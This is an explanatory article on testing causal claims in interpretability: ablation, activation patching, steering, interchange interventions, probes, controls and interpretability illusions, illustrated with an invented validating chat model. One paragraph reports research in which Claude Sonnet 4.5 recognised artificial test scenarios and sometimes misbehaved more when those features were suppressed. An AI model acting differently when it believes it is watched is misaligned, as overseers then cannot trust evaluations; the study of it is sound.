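# Testing whether a feature, a neuron or a set of training data causes a model's behaviour

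## What does it mean to say that a component or a set of training data drives a behaviour?

Interpretability researchers study what neural networks learn and why they produce their outputs. Many of their findings are causal claims that part of a network, or part of its training data, is responsible for a behaviour such as refusing a request or flattering the user. These claims are useful to developers because each one suggests a remedy, such as editing the part or removing the data. They are also fairly easy to get wrong. Part of a network can be active every time the behaviour occurs without contributing to it, and a training example can be nearly identical to an output that the model would have produced without it.

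### How a language model turns text into output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two kinds of part. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that the list at the word "it" can take up something from a noun ten words earlier. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the list at each position separately. Every part adds its result to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after a given layer as

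total = input token's list + sum over all layers so far of (attention output + MLP output)

After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token, samples one, adds it to the text and starts again. Because each part adds its contribution to the total, an experimenter can remove or replace one contribution and let the rest of the computation run.

A part's activation is the number, or list of numbers, that it computes for a given input. Activations change with the input, while the weights, which are the numbers that determine how each part computes, stay the same while the model runs. A component is any part of the model's internals that an experimenter can change on its own. The smallest component in common use is the neuron, a single number inside an MLP.

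Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because such neurons can also arise in networks with enough dimensions for every concept. Whatever the cause, researchers have largely moved from studying neurons to studying features, which are directions in activation space that someone claims represent one concept each.

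Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a common tool for finding features. An SAE is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It turns an activation h into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds an approximation ĥ by adding up the directions that belong to the non-zero entries. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many activations:

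‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither term measures how the original model uses a feature. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, so the name is a hypothesis too.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that someone claims carry out one task together. For example, in small transformers given the sequence A B C A B, one attention head copies information about each token to the next position. A second head uses this information to find the token that followed the earlier B, so the model predicts C.

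A model's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The training procedure runs the model on a batch of text, measures how little probability the model gave to the tokens that came next (the loss), and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers first repeat this over an enormous general corpus, which is called pretraining, and then over smaller datasets such as example dialogues, which is called fine-tuning. All the examples adjust the same weights, and the effect of each adjustment depends on the ones before it, so the finished model has no separate part where a researcher could look for one example's contribution.

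### Three claims about one behaviour

An invented case will serve from here on. A company runs a chat model. When a user writes "My father died in March and I still can't sleep", the reply opens by telling them that their feelings are valid, and it does the same for most users in distress. Three researchers offer explanations:

- One neuron in layer 20 causes it.
- One SAE feature, with the label "emotional validation", causes it.
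- A slice of the fine-tuning data, 3,000 dialogues in the style of a counsellor, causes it.

The three do not compete. The neuron could be part of how the feature works, and the dialogues could be why either exists.

The claim that something "causes" a behaviour is too vague to test, though. An experiment needs an estimand, the exact quantity it is meant to measure, with its inputs and interventions stated. An intervention is a deliberate change to a component or to the training data, made to see what changes in the output. For the neuron claim, one estimand would be the change in the share of validating replies, over all messages from distressed users in a given month, when the experimenter holds the neuron at its average value on neutral messages. Holding it at zero, using a different month or changing the rule for what counts as validating would each give a different estimand, so two teams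 can both report "the effect of the neuron" and have measured different things.

### Pearl's three rungs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls them seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom, doing covers whether an aspirin will cure a headache, and imagining covers whether the headache would have gone had the patient acted differently. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, applies the ladder to language models, using refusal as its example. The same reasoning also applies to the validating model.

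Suppose the first researcher records the neuron on thousands of messages and finds that its activation is high whenever the reply validates. In symbols, P(validation | neuron high) is greater than P(validation). She can use the neuron to predict whether the reply will validate, but this does not show that the neuron contributes to the validation, because an earlier layer may detect distress and drive both the neuron and the reply.

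To reach the second rung, she sets the neuron to a low value herself and compares P(validation | do(neuron = low)) with the usual rate of validation. Pearl's "do" means that someone imposes the value from outside, so the neuron's usual causes no longer determine it. If validation falls, changing the neuron changes the behaviour under the conditions tested. This does not show that the neuron is *the* mechanism, or that the effect would hold for other kinds of message.

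The third rung concerns a single case. If the model validated one particular user last Tuesday, would it have done so had the neuron's activation been low? Such questions are very hard in medicine because a patient can't go through the same illness both with and without a treatment. A network is easier to rerun, since the experimenter can use the same message, weights and random draws and alter one activation. The experimenter must still decide what else to hold fixed. Letting later components respond to the change can produce a different reply from keeping them at their original values. Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims need an explicit causal model that settles this choice, and they regard most such claims as unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic about a single rerun with every choice written down, but fair about the looser counterfactual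 language that researchers often use to describe average effects.

The same ladder applies to the other two claims:

| Rung | Feature claim | Data claim |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature is more active on messages that get a validating reply. | The dialogues contain wording that turns up in the replies. |
| Intervention | Over a set of test messages, replies validate less often once the experimenter switches the feature off. | Models retrained without the dialogues validate less often than models trained with them. |
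| Counterfactual | This reply to this user would not have validated had the feature been off. | This model would not validate had its own training run gone ahead without the dialogues. |

Search tools can supply large amounts of the first kind of evidence about data. One of them, OLMoTrace, finds the longest stretches of a model's output that occur word for word in a corpus of trillions of tokens. Barez and colleagues rightly class it as a retrieval tool more than a measure of influence, since "your feelings are valid" probably occurs in many thousands of web pages besides the 3,000 dialogues.

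More data from a lower rung do not amount to evidence on a higher one. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the answers to interventional and counterfactual questions. Recording a million activations instead of a thousand therefore does little to settle the claim about the neuron. Interventions have a related weakness, because several explanations may fit the same result. A later section discusses this problem, known as identifiability.

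### Necessity and sufficiency

Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Experimenters usually test necessity by ablation, which replaces the component's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. To test sufficiency, they copy the component's activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that does not. For example, an experimenter might copy the neuron's value from the bereavement message into a run on "What time does the pharmacy open?" If the model then replies that the user's feelings are valid, the neuron is sufficient in that setting.

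A component can have either property without the other. If two neurons can each trigger validation, ablating either one alone changes nothing because the other still triggers it, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. A component that the model needs to write grammatical English is necessary for validation, but only because ablating it abolishes every coherent reply. That result shows very little about validation in particular, which is why a good ablation study also measures behaviours that should survive. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

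The survey treats ablation as the test of necessity, but Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the third rung, because it concerns what a given input would have produced, whereas experiments mostly report averages. For example, if ablating the neuron stops validation on 100 messages out of 1,000 and starts it on another 100, the average effect is zero, even though the ablation changed the replies to 200 users.

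Necessity and sufficiency also apply to training data. The dialogues are necessary if a model trained without them does not validate, and sufficient if the behaviour appears when they are added to a fine-tuning set that would not otherwise produce it. Training data can also have a backup, because pretraining text full of sympathetic advice columns might teach the model to validate even without the dialogues.

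### Changing a finished model and changing its training

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) stresses how much the study of components and the study of training data have in common. Both fields assign scores for responsibility by removing components or data, computing gradients (how fast the output changes as something else changes) or fitting simple linear approximations. Although the two fields share these techniques, the counterfactuals behind them are different.

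A claim that a component drives a behaviour is about a model that has already been trained. The test changes one activation during one run, leaves the weights fixed, and takes seconds. A claim that a set of training data drives a behaviour is about a model trained without that data, which may not exist yet. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes the ideal test, which is to remove the subset, retrain by the same procedure, and measure how much the loss on a chosen test query changes. Retraining may change any weight in the network. Because this test needs a separate training run for each subset, most methods of training data attribution (TDA), which score how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, estimate the result without doing all of those runs.

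Even the ideal version does not reach the third rung. *GUDA* (2026), a paper on models that generate images, calls the comparison between models trained with and without a group of data "counterfactual", but states that this is not a counterfactual about an individual case in Pearl's sense. Besides the missing data, a second training run usually differs from the first in its starting weights and the order of its examples, which are random choices fixed by a number called the seed. If the retrained model validates less, some of the drop may come from a new seed.

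In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers often confuse two questions. One is what would generally happen if developers reshuffled the data and trained again. The other is how each example affected this particular model in the training run that actually took place. The answers can differ because examples that come late in training have more influence on the result. The dialogues might strongly affect the company's model because they came last, but affect a typical model trained on the same mixture much less.

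We can also know which components drive a behaviour without knowing what caused it to develop during training. Barez and colleagues note that ablating an induction head, the second of the two heads in the A B C A B circuit, in a finished model shows only that the model depends on it at that point, not that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop. To test whether it did, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the circuit could form within a single layer. One-layer models then learned to use earlier context in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned to do so sooner.

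In the invented case, the neuron could drive validation even though the model would have developed such a neuron from its pretraining text alone, which would make the neuron claim true and the data claim false. The reverse would hold if training on the dialogues produced the behaviour but spread it so widely through the network that no single neuron matters. *ExPLAIND* (2025) proposes scores that cover components, training examples and training steps together, though most work still handles them separately.

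### Decoding a concept that the model does not use

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. If a probe can predict from layer 20's activations whether a user is distressed, the information is decodable there, but the model may not use it.

A toy network shows that part of an activation can correlate with a behaviour without driving it. Suppose the activation has two numbers, a and b. The first is 1 when the message contains a feeling word such as "sad", and the second is 1 when the user is in distress, whatever words they choose. The later layers compute the score 4a + 0b, and the model validates when the score is above 2. A probe on b picks out distressed users perfectly, and b correlates with validation because distressed people often use feeling words. The evidence on the first rung therefore looks strong, but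 setting b to zero changes no reply because b has no weight in the score.

In the toy example, the zero is directly visible. In a real network, many nonlinear layers lie between an activation and the reply, so the experimenter has to intervene. Amnesic probing, a method from Elazar and colleagues, removes the part of the activation h that lies along the probe's direction w, leaving h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, and then measures whether the behaviour changes. A clear change is evidence that the model uses the information, provided that the removal did not damage other concepts. If the behaviour doesn't change, that is weaker evidence that the information is unused, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues warn.

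The gap also appears in trained models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates true from false statements, broke its direction down into SAE features and ablated different sets of them. A feature's closeness to the probe's direction was a poor indicator of whether the model relied on it. Ablating features chosen for both closeness and activity flipped the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as ablating those chosen for closeness alone. This held across five seeds and on data not used to choose the features. However, the paper tested only one probe, and even the better selection flipped only 17.6% of cases.

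Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects in a picture. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from the tokens that cover the objects, but swapping in activations from another picture left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the same swap changed the answer, although probes recovered little information about the count there. A researcher who used probe accuracy to choose which layers to study would have skipped the middle ones.

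## How is a component tested by changing it inside the model?

A probe recovers information from a model without changing it. To test whether the model uses that information, an experimenter overwrites an activation partway through a run, lets the later layers continue from the new value, and compares the output with that of an unchanged run. The main methods differ in the replacement value they use and in how much of the model the change can affect.

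### Ablation

Ablation can write in zero, an average or a value from another input, and each of these removes something different. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into two parts, and the same split works for any component:

activation on input x = μ + δ(x)

A component's activation on input x can be written as μ + δ(x), where μ is its average over a reference set of inputs and δ(x) is the departure from that average on x. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Resample ablation substitutes the component's activation on another input x′, which is μ + δ(x′), so the value is realistic but doesn't correspond to x.

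Suppose the neuron in layer 20 averages 6 on neutral messages and 9 on messages from distressed users, and the later layers write fluent English only while it stays above 3, because it always did so in training. Setting it to zero stops the validation only because it turns every reply into gibberish. If the neuron drives validation, setting it to 6, its average on neutral messages, stops the validation and leaves the rest of the reply intact. But if the experimenter uses the average over distressed messages, 9, hardly anything changes, even though the neuron matters. Anyone reporting a mean ablation therefore has to name the reference set used to compute the average.

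Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for an activation. SAE features are a partial exception, since nearly all of them are zero on any given input.

With any of these values, a fall in the behaviour is evidence that the component is necessary under the conditions tested. To test whether a component or circuit is sufficient, the experimenter ablates everything else. This disrupts the model much more, because thousands of activations may take unusual values at once, and the scores are harder to interpret. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), one set of attention heads in a Llama model preserved much of the model's accuracy when every other head was set to zero, yet removing that set did far less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that a high score on the sufficiency test can reflect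 redundancy, or the removal of other heads that were interfering.

### Activation patching in both directions

Ablation removes everything that a component carries. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", one activation may encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence is about a location. Losing any of this information could make the answer wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend activation patching in most situations. It uses a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in", and swaps activations between the two runs. Only swaps in components that process this difference affect the output. Using an Italian version of the same sentence as the second prompt would instead locate the information about language.

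Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure as three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and save the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, which does not, and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean one.

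If the third run produces the clean answer, the restored activation was sufficient to bring the behaviour back in that setting. Researchers call this denoising. In the reverse test, called noising, they insert a corrupted activation into a clean run. If the behaviour then breaks, the clean activation was necessary for it.

The usual measure is the logit difference. Logits are the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities, and the logit difference is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. To compare effects across prompts, researchers normalise it:

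recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted prompt and 2.0 after the patch. Recovery is then (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75, so the patch closed three quarters of the gap. In a noising experiment, which starts from the clean run, the same score would mean that the corrupted value removed only a quarter of the gap.

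Recovery can fall below 0 if a component works against the behaviour, and it can exceed 1. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, limits the score to between 0 and 1 to make confidence intervals easier to compute. A patch that makes recovery negative then gets the same score as a patch that does nothing.

Nor do the recoveries of separate components have to add up to 1, because components combine in different ways. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two components, A and B, that feed a third:

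| How A and B combine | Restore one clean value in a corrupted run | Insert one corrupted value in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed (AND) | Nothing changes, because the other is still corrupted | The behaviour breaks |
| Either is enough (OR) | The behaviour returns | Nothing changes, because the other still works |

A researcher who only restores clean values will miss A and B in the first row, and one who only inserts corrupted values will miss them in the second. The OR pattern occurs in real models, where backup components take over after an ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for these backups by removing the main components first.

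The result also depends on where a component sits in the model. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's toy cases, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, because its saved value already includes the effects of earlier components. Restoring the head alone has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. A strong result for a late component therefore doesn't show that an earlier one is unimportant, and only noising would identify the head here.

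### Path patching

Ordinary patching lets every later part of the model react to the change. Suppose changing component A alters the output, and component B lies between A and the output. A might act only through B. Or A might act on the output directly, while B responds to A by strengthening or weakening that effect. Patching A doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Path patching separates A's direct effect on the output from its effect through B by changing A's contribution to only one receiver. Because contributions to the residual stream add up, the experimenter can replace A's clean contribution with its corrupted one in the total that the output stage receives, and leave B's input alone. The output then changes if A has a direct effect and stays the same if A acts only through B.

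Connections, like components, can be patched in either direction. In the "Nobel Peace" model, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is sufficient, because the head then passes the right signal to the neuron without further patching. An experimenter who instead corrupts everything the model doesn't need must leave those two connections clean, and also the one from the head to the neuron.

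### Steering

Steering pushes the model towards a behaviour instead of copying a value from another run. In the simplest form, the experimenter chooses a direction v and a strength α, then adds αv to the activation h. With an SAE, she can fix one feature at a chosen value and rebuild the activation from the edited feature values.

If raising the "emotional validation" feature makes the model validate someone who asked when the pharmacy opens, the feature at that strength is sufficient to trigger validation. This doesn't show that the feature triggers validation on the bereavement message, where its value may be much lower or the model may rely on something else. Lowering the feature on that message, which is close to an ablation, helps test whether the feature is necessary there.

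In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) used steering to test whether features match their labels. They chose ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts that a model could plausibly answer while mentioning any of them. In four models with up to 8 billion parameters, they increased the feature for each topic and measured how often the text mentioned that topic. Another language model scored the text for coherence. Because the same steering strength may have a small effect with one method and a large effect with another, they compared methods by how far each edit moved the activation.

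Success varied a lot between features and models, and the edits often damaged the text. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. This result matters a lot to a developer who wants control, but less for a causal claim, since a feature can represent coffee even if there are easier ways to make a model talk about coffee. A failure to steer is also ambiguous. SAE features did worse than a method that reads activations directly as scores for words, and Bhalla and colleagues think wrong labels on the features were a likely reason.

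### Tests of a whole explanation

Patching can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. An interchange intervention tests a claim about what it computes. The researcher writes down a small causal model, states which network component holds each of its variables, and swaps a variable's value between two inputs in both the small model and the network. If the claim is correct, the small model and the network should give the same outputs after the swap.

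One claim might be that the neuron in layer 20 stores whether the user is in distress. The small model has two variables, distress and question, and its one rule is to validate if the user is in distress and has not asked a factual question. A rival explanation is that the neuron stores the decision to validate. In the table, the experimenter runs the network on the message in the first column but gives the neuron the value it had on the message in the second column.

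| Message being run | Message supplying the neuron's value | Prediction if the neuron stores distress | Prediction if it stores the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm painting the kitchen" | "My father died and I can't sleep" | Validates | Validates |
| "What time does the pharmacy open?" | "My father died and I can't sleep" | Does not validate | Validates |
| "I'm painting the kitchen" | "My father died. Which form do I need?" | Validates | Does not validate |

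The swap in the top row is ordinary patching, and its result does not distinguish between the explanations. The bottom row is the most demanding test. Under the rule, neither message would get a validating reply on its own, but the combination should. If the network's reply to the combination is neutral, the distress explanation is wrong, however well the neuron did in the top row.

Causal abstraction is the theory behind this procedure, which Geiger and colleagues developed. It asks whether a simple model matches a network under corresponding interventions as well as on ordinary inputs. In Asiaee's notation, τ translates the network's activations into the simple model's variables, and ω translates an intervention i on those variables into a change inside the network. The requirement for an input x is

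τ(state of the network on x after ω(i)) ≈ state of the simple model on x after i

Researchers commonly report the share of swaps on which the two outputs agree, called interchange intervention accuracy.

In causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, the experimenter replaces everything that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks that the behaviour does *not* change. In the "Nobel Peace" model, the explanation is that the head's output depends only on "Nobel", the neuron's output depends only on the head's output and the word "Peace", and nothing else matters. So the experimenter takes the head's output from a run on "Nobel kettle", the representation of "Peace" from a run on "purple Peace", and all remaining activations from runs on random words. If the explanation is right, the model still produces "Prize" with these replacements. But if the head copies "Nobel"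 only when "Peace" is also present, it would copy nothing on "Nobel kettle", "Prize" would no longer be the top prediction, and the explanation would fail the test.

An explanation can pass a scrubbing test by ruling out very little. If a researcher claims that every detail of every part of the model matters, there is nothing to replace, so the behaviour doesn't change. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest judging a circuit by its size as well as its score, so that recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components rates higher than recovering 90% with 10%.

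### How the experimenter's choices change the answer

Zhang and Nanda published the first systematic comparison of patching methods. They re-examined an influential result from Meng and colleagues, who had located factual recall in the early and middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. Meng's team corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the representation of the subject, for example "The Eiffel Tower". When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum", the peak in the patching effect around layer 16 became much weaker. The peak with the noise method was two to five times as high, depending on the setting.

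Zhang and Nanda found a possible reason in GPT-2 small, where researchers had already mapped a circuit for choosing between names. In "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. With noise on the second "John", they split it between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). Zhang and Nanda then restored the earlier heads that normally guide this choice. Recovery was 1.04 when they corrupted the prompt by swapping names, but only 0.49 when they used noise. The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. They did not call the noise results illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks word replacement gave a sharper peak than noise.

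Even with word replacement, the result depends on which words are replaced. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John", patching missed most of the three heads that copy the name, but nearly every variant of the method found all three when they replaced the first "John" and "Mary" instead.

The same experiment can give different results under different metrics. In the earlier example, where the patch had a recovery of 0.75, we can assume for simplicity that the model has only two possible answers. A logit difference of d then corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) for the right answer.

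| Metric | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Right answer ranked first (1 = yes) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

On the last metric, the component appears to account for the whole behaviour. Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the behaviour. Zhang and Nanda missed one such attention head because the corrupted prompt had already reduced the correct name's probability to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03.

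Both guides favour the logit difference, but it can also show a recovery when a patch has restored nothing. For example, a patch that disrupts the model so that it scores both answers equally moves the logit difference from −1.0 to 0, which gives a recovery of 0.25. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the score of each answer separately.

More recent work has compared zeros and averages as replacement values. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated circuits for six tasks in five models, first with zeros and then with averages. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the drops in accuracy from the two methods correlated at 0.97. *Beyond Importance* (2026) likewise found that its classification of components in GPT-2 small still held when mean ablation replaced zero ablation, though the size of the effect changed.

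Smaller differences depend more on the replacement value. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits from different bands of inputs and tested whether each worked best on its own band. With resample ablation, each had a small but statistically significant advantage in every model. With mean ablation the advantage was not significant in any model, and with zero ablation it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from real specialisation. Together with Li and Subramani's result, this suggests that changing the replacement value will often leave a large effect intact but may change the ranking of two similar circuits.

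The strength of an intervention can matter even more than its type. Asiaee compressed a network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and tested the compressed version with interchange interventions. When each unit had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image, one compressed version agreed with the original on 98% of trials. Agreement fell to 56% when the chance was 50%. Each figure describes a different set of interventions, so neither can be treated as the single accuracy of the explanation.

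### Controls

Removing any large piece of a network tends to do some harm, so a drop in performance means little without a comparison. Li and Subramani matched each circuit with a random set of components from outside it, with the same number of attention heads and the same number of MLP blocks. They then calculated

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

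If a model scores 90% intact, 80% without a random set of components as large as the circuit, and 35% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (80 − 35) / 90 = 0.5. Removing the circuit lowers accuracy by 45 points more than removing the random set does, which is half of the original accuracy. In experiments with zero ablation, circuits made of heads and MLP blocks had an average necessity of 0.56 when selected with one fast approximation to patching and 0.11 when selected with another.

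They then tested whether the damage was specific by comparing the effect on each task of ablating its own circuit with that of ablating the other five tasks' circuits. For the circuits that had averaged 0.56, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points. These circuits were clearly more important than random components, but mostly because every task depended on them. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with a difference of 29.4 points. A random control therefore doesn't show whether a circuit is specific to a task, which requires a test on unrelated behaviours. With the random control alone, the larger circuits would have looked far more informative than they are.

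The same two controls are important when a developer suppresses features in a deployed model. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes an experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Researchers identified features that became active when the model faced artificial test scenarios, and used steering to suppress them. The model then commented much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Recognising a test may have been improving its behaviour, or suppressing features may make a model less reliable in general. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by suppressing random features to the same degree and by testing abilities unrelated to being evaluated.

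Li and Subramani made both comparisons with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They ablated the features selected for each task and, as a control, random ones. The selected features were about as necessary as the neurons selected in the same model. Ablating those neurons reduced accuracy more than ablating random ones, by an average of 57% of the model's original accuracy. The features were also specific. Ablating a task's own features reduced accuracy more than ablating the features for other tasks, by 28.3% of the original accuracy. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks showed no such gap.

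Chosen and random components can also differ sharply in effect when only a few are tested. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) searched a 12-layer model for the fewest components that could produce a given prediction with every other component at that position set to zero. Eight were typically enough, while eight random components failed on all 115 predictions. In a separate test, Oskin removed the eight components that contributed most to another component's activation, and the activation fell to 0.34 times its original value. Removing eight random components from the same pool left it at 1.0004 times the original.

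Beating a random set is a weak test, however, when nearly any sensible method would pass it. Oskin also built larger sets by tracing each component's inputs back through the model, and compared them with sets of the same size chosen by a simple ranking of direct contribution. On 28 predictions, the traced sets preserved the answer in 54% of cases and the ranked sets in 32%, while random sets preserved it in none. On 150 predictions, the ranked sets did better, preserving the answer in 65% of cases against 60% for the traced sets. Tracing therefore had no advantage over the simpler ranking, which a comparison with random sets alone would not have shown.

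Experimenters should also try several strengths. If the neuron drives validation, lowering it from 9 to 8, then 7, then 6 should usually reduce validation in stages. If validation doesn't change until the model breaks down altogether, damage is a better explanation. A later layer may also act as a threshold and make the change sudden, but testing a single strength can't distinguish a threshold from a breakdown. Plotting the behaviour against coherence and accuracy on unrelated questions shows whether a range of strengths changes only the behaviour.

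Finally, average effects should be reported alongside effects for individual inputs. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of neurons for each example of a task as that example's circuit, then identified the neurons that appeared in at least half of the examples. Ablating these common neurons did much more harm than ablating random ones, so the average result was real. But they made up a median of only about 4% of an individual example's circuit, so they shouldn't be read as the mechanism behind any particular answer.

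## Why can a successful intervention still support the wrong conclusion?

A good control shows that an intervention changed the output by more than general damage would. Researchers usually go further and conclude that the model uses the component on ordinary inputs, that no other component does the same work, or that the component represents a particular concept. Each of these conclusions can be wrong even though the measured effect is real.

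### Patches that open an unused route

A feature is a direction, so an experimenter can test it by patching along that direction and leaving the rest of the activation alone. If v is a direction of length 1 and h is the activation in the run being changed, the patch is

patched activation = h + (p_source − p_target)v

where p is the position of each run's activation along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output exactly as predicted even if the model does not normally use v.

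Two numbers are enough to see how. Suppose an MLP in the validating model has the activation (a, b). The number a is 1 on messages from distressed users and −1 on neutral ones, but later layers give it no weight. The number b is 0 on every message, although later layers would respond if it changed. The decision to validate reaches the output by another route, which supplies a score s of 1 for distressed users and −1 for neutral messages:

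validation score = s + 0a + 2b

The model validates when the score is positive, so this MLP plays no part in the behaviour. Suppose an experimenter patches from a distressed message into a neutral one along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The distressed message is at 1/√2 along v and the neutral one is at −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 · v = (1, 1) to the neutral message's activation, (−1, 0).

| What the experimenter patches | Neutral message's activation afterwards | Validation score |
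|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | −1 |
| a only | (1, 0) | −1 |
| b only | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| The diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the patch along the diagonal direction v makes the model validate. The two messages differ in a, and because v has components along both a and b, the patch turns that difference into a change in b. Makelov and colleagues call the direction of a "causally disconnected" and the direction of b "dormant", and they call the result an interpretability illusion.

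A search might find this diagonal, even though nobody would choose it by hand. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to adjust a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small converts 3,072 numbers into 768, so the search has at least 2,304 independent disconnected directions to work with, none of which affects what the layer passes on.

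Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for where GPT-2 small stores whether the repeated name came first or second in the name-choosing task. They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names, as a percentage. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Location | Direction found by DAS | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
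|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. But the direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole MLP makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. DAS could find an effective direction in the MLP even after its weights were replaced with random numbers.

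Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test also fails directions that everyone accepts. Their example is a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three hidden activations (x, 0, x) and outputs their sum, weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The third activation carries x to the output. Yet when Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of its direction and patched from x = 5 into x = 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

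That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, it becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5. The patch then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), the output rises by 2 × 1.6 + 0.8 = 4, and the result is 5 again. However, the illusory direction in the same network also passes the test after rescaling, because the network has only one output number, so we can't tell from this network whether the test is sound.

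Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. This seems too dismissive, because the patch still made the right name much less likely. The average logit difference was about 3.5, which means odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and the patch cut that difference by 46.7%, which lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Several components usually share this kind of work, so one can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may simply have forced the model to give one answer.

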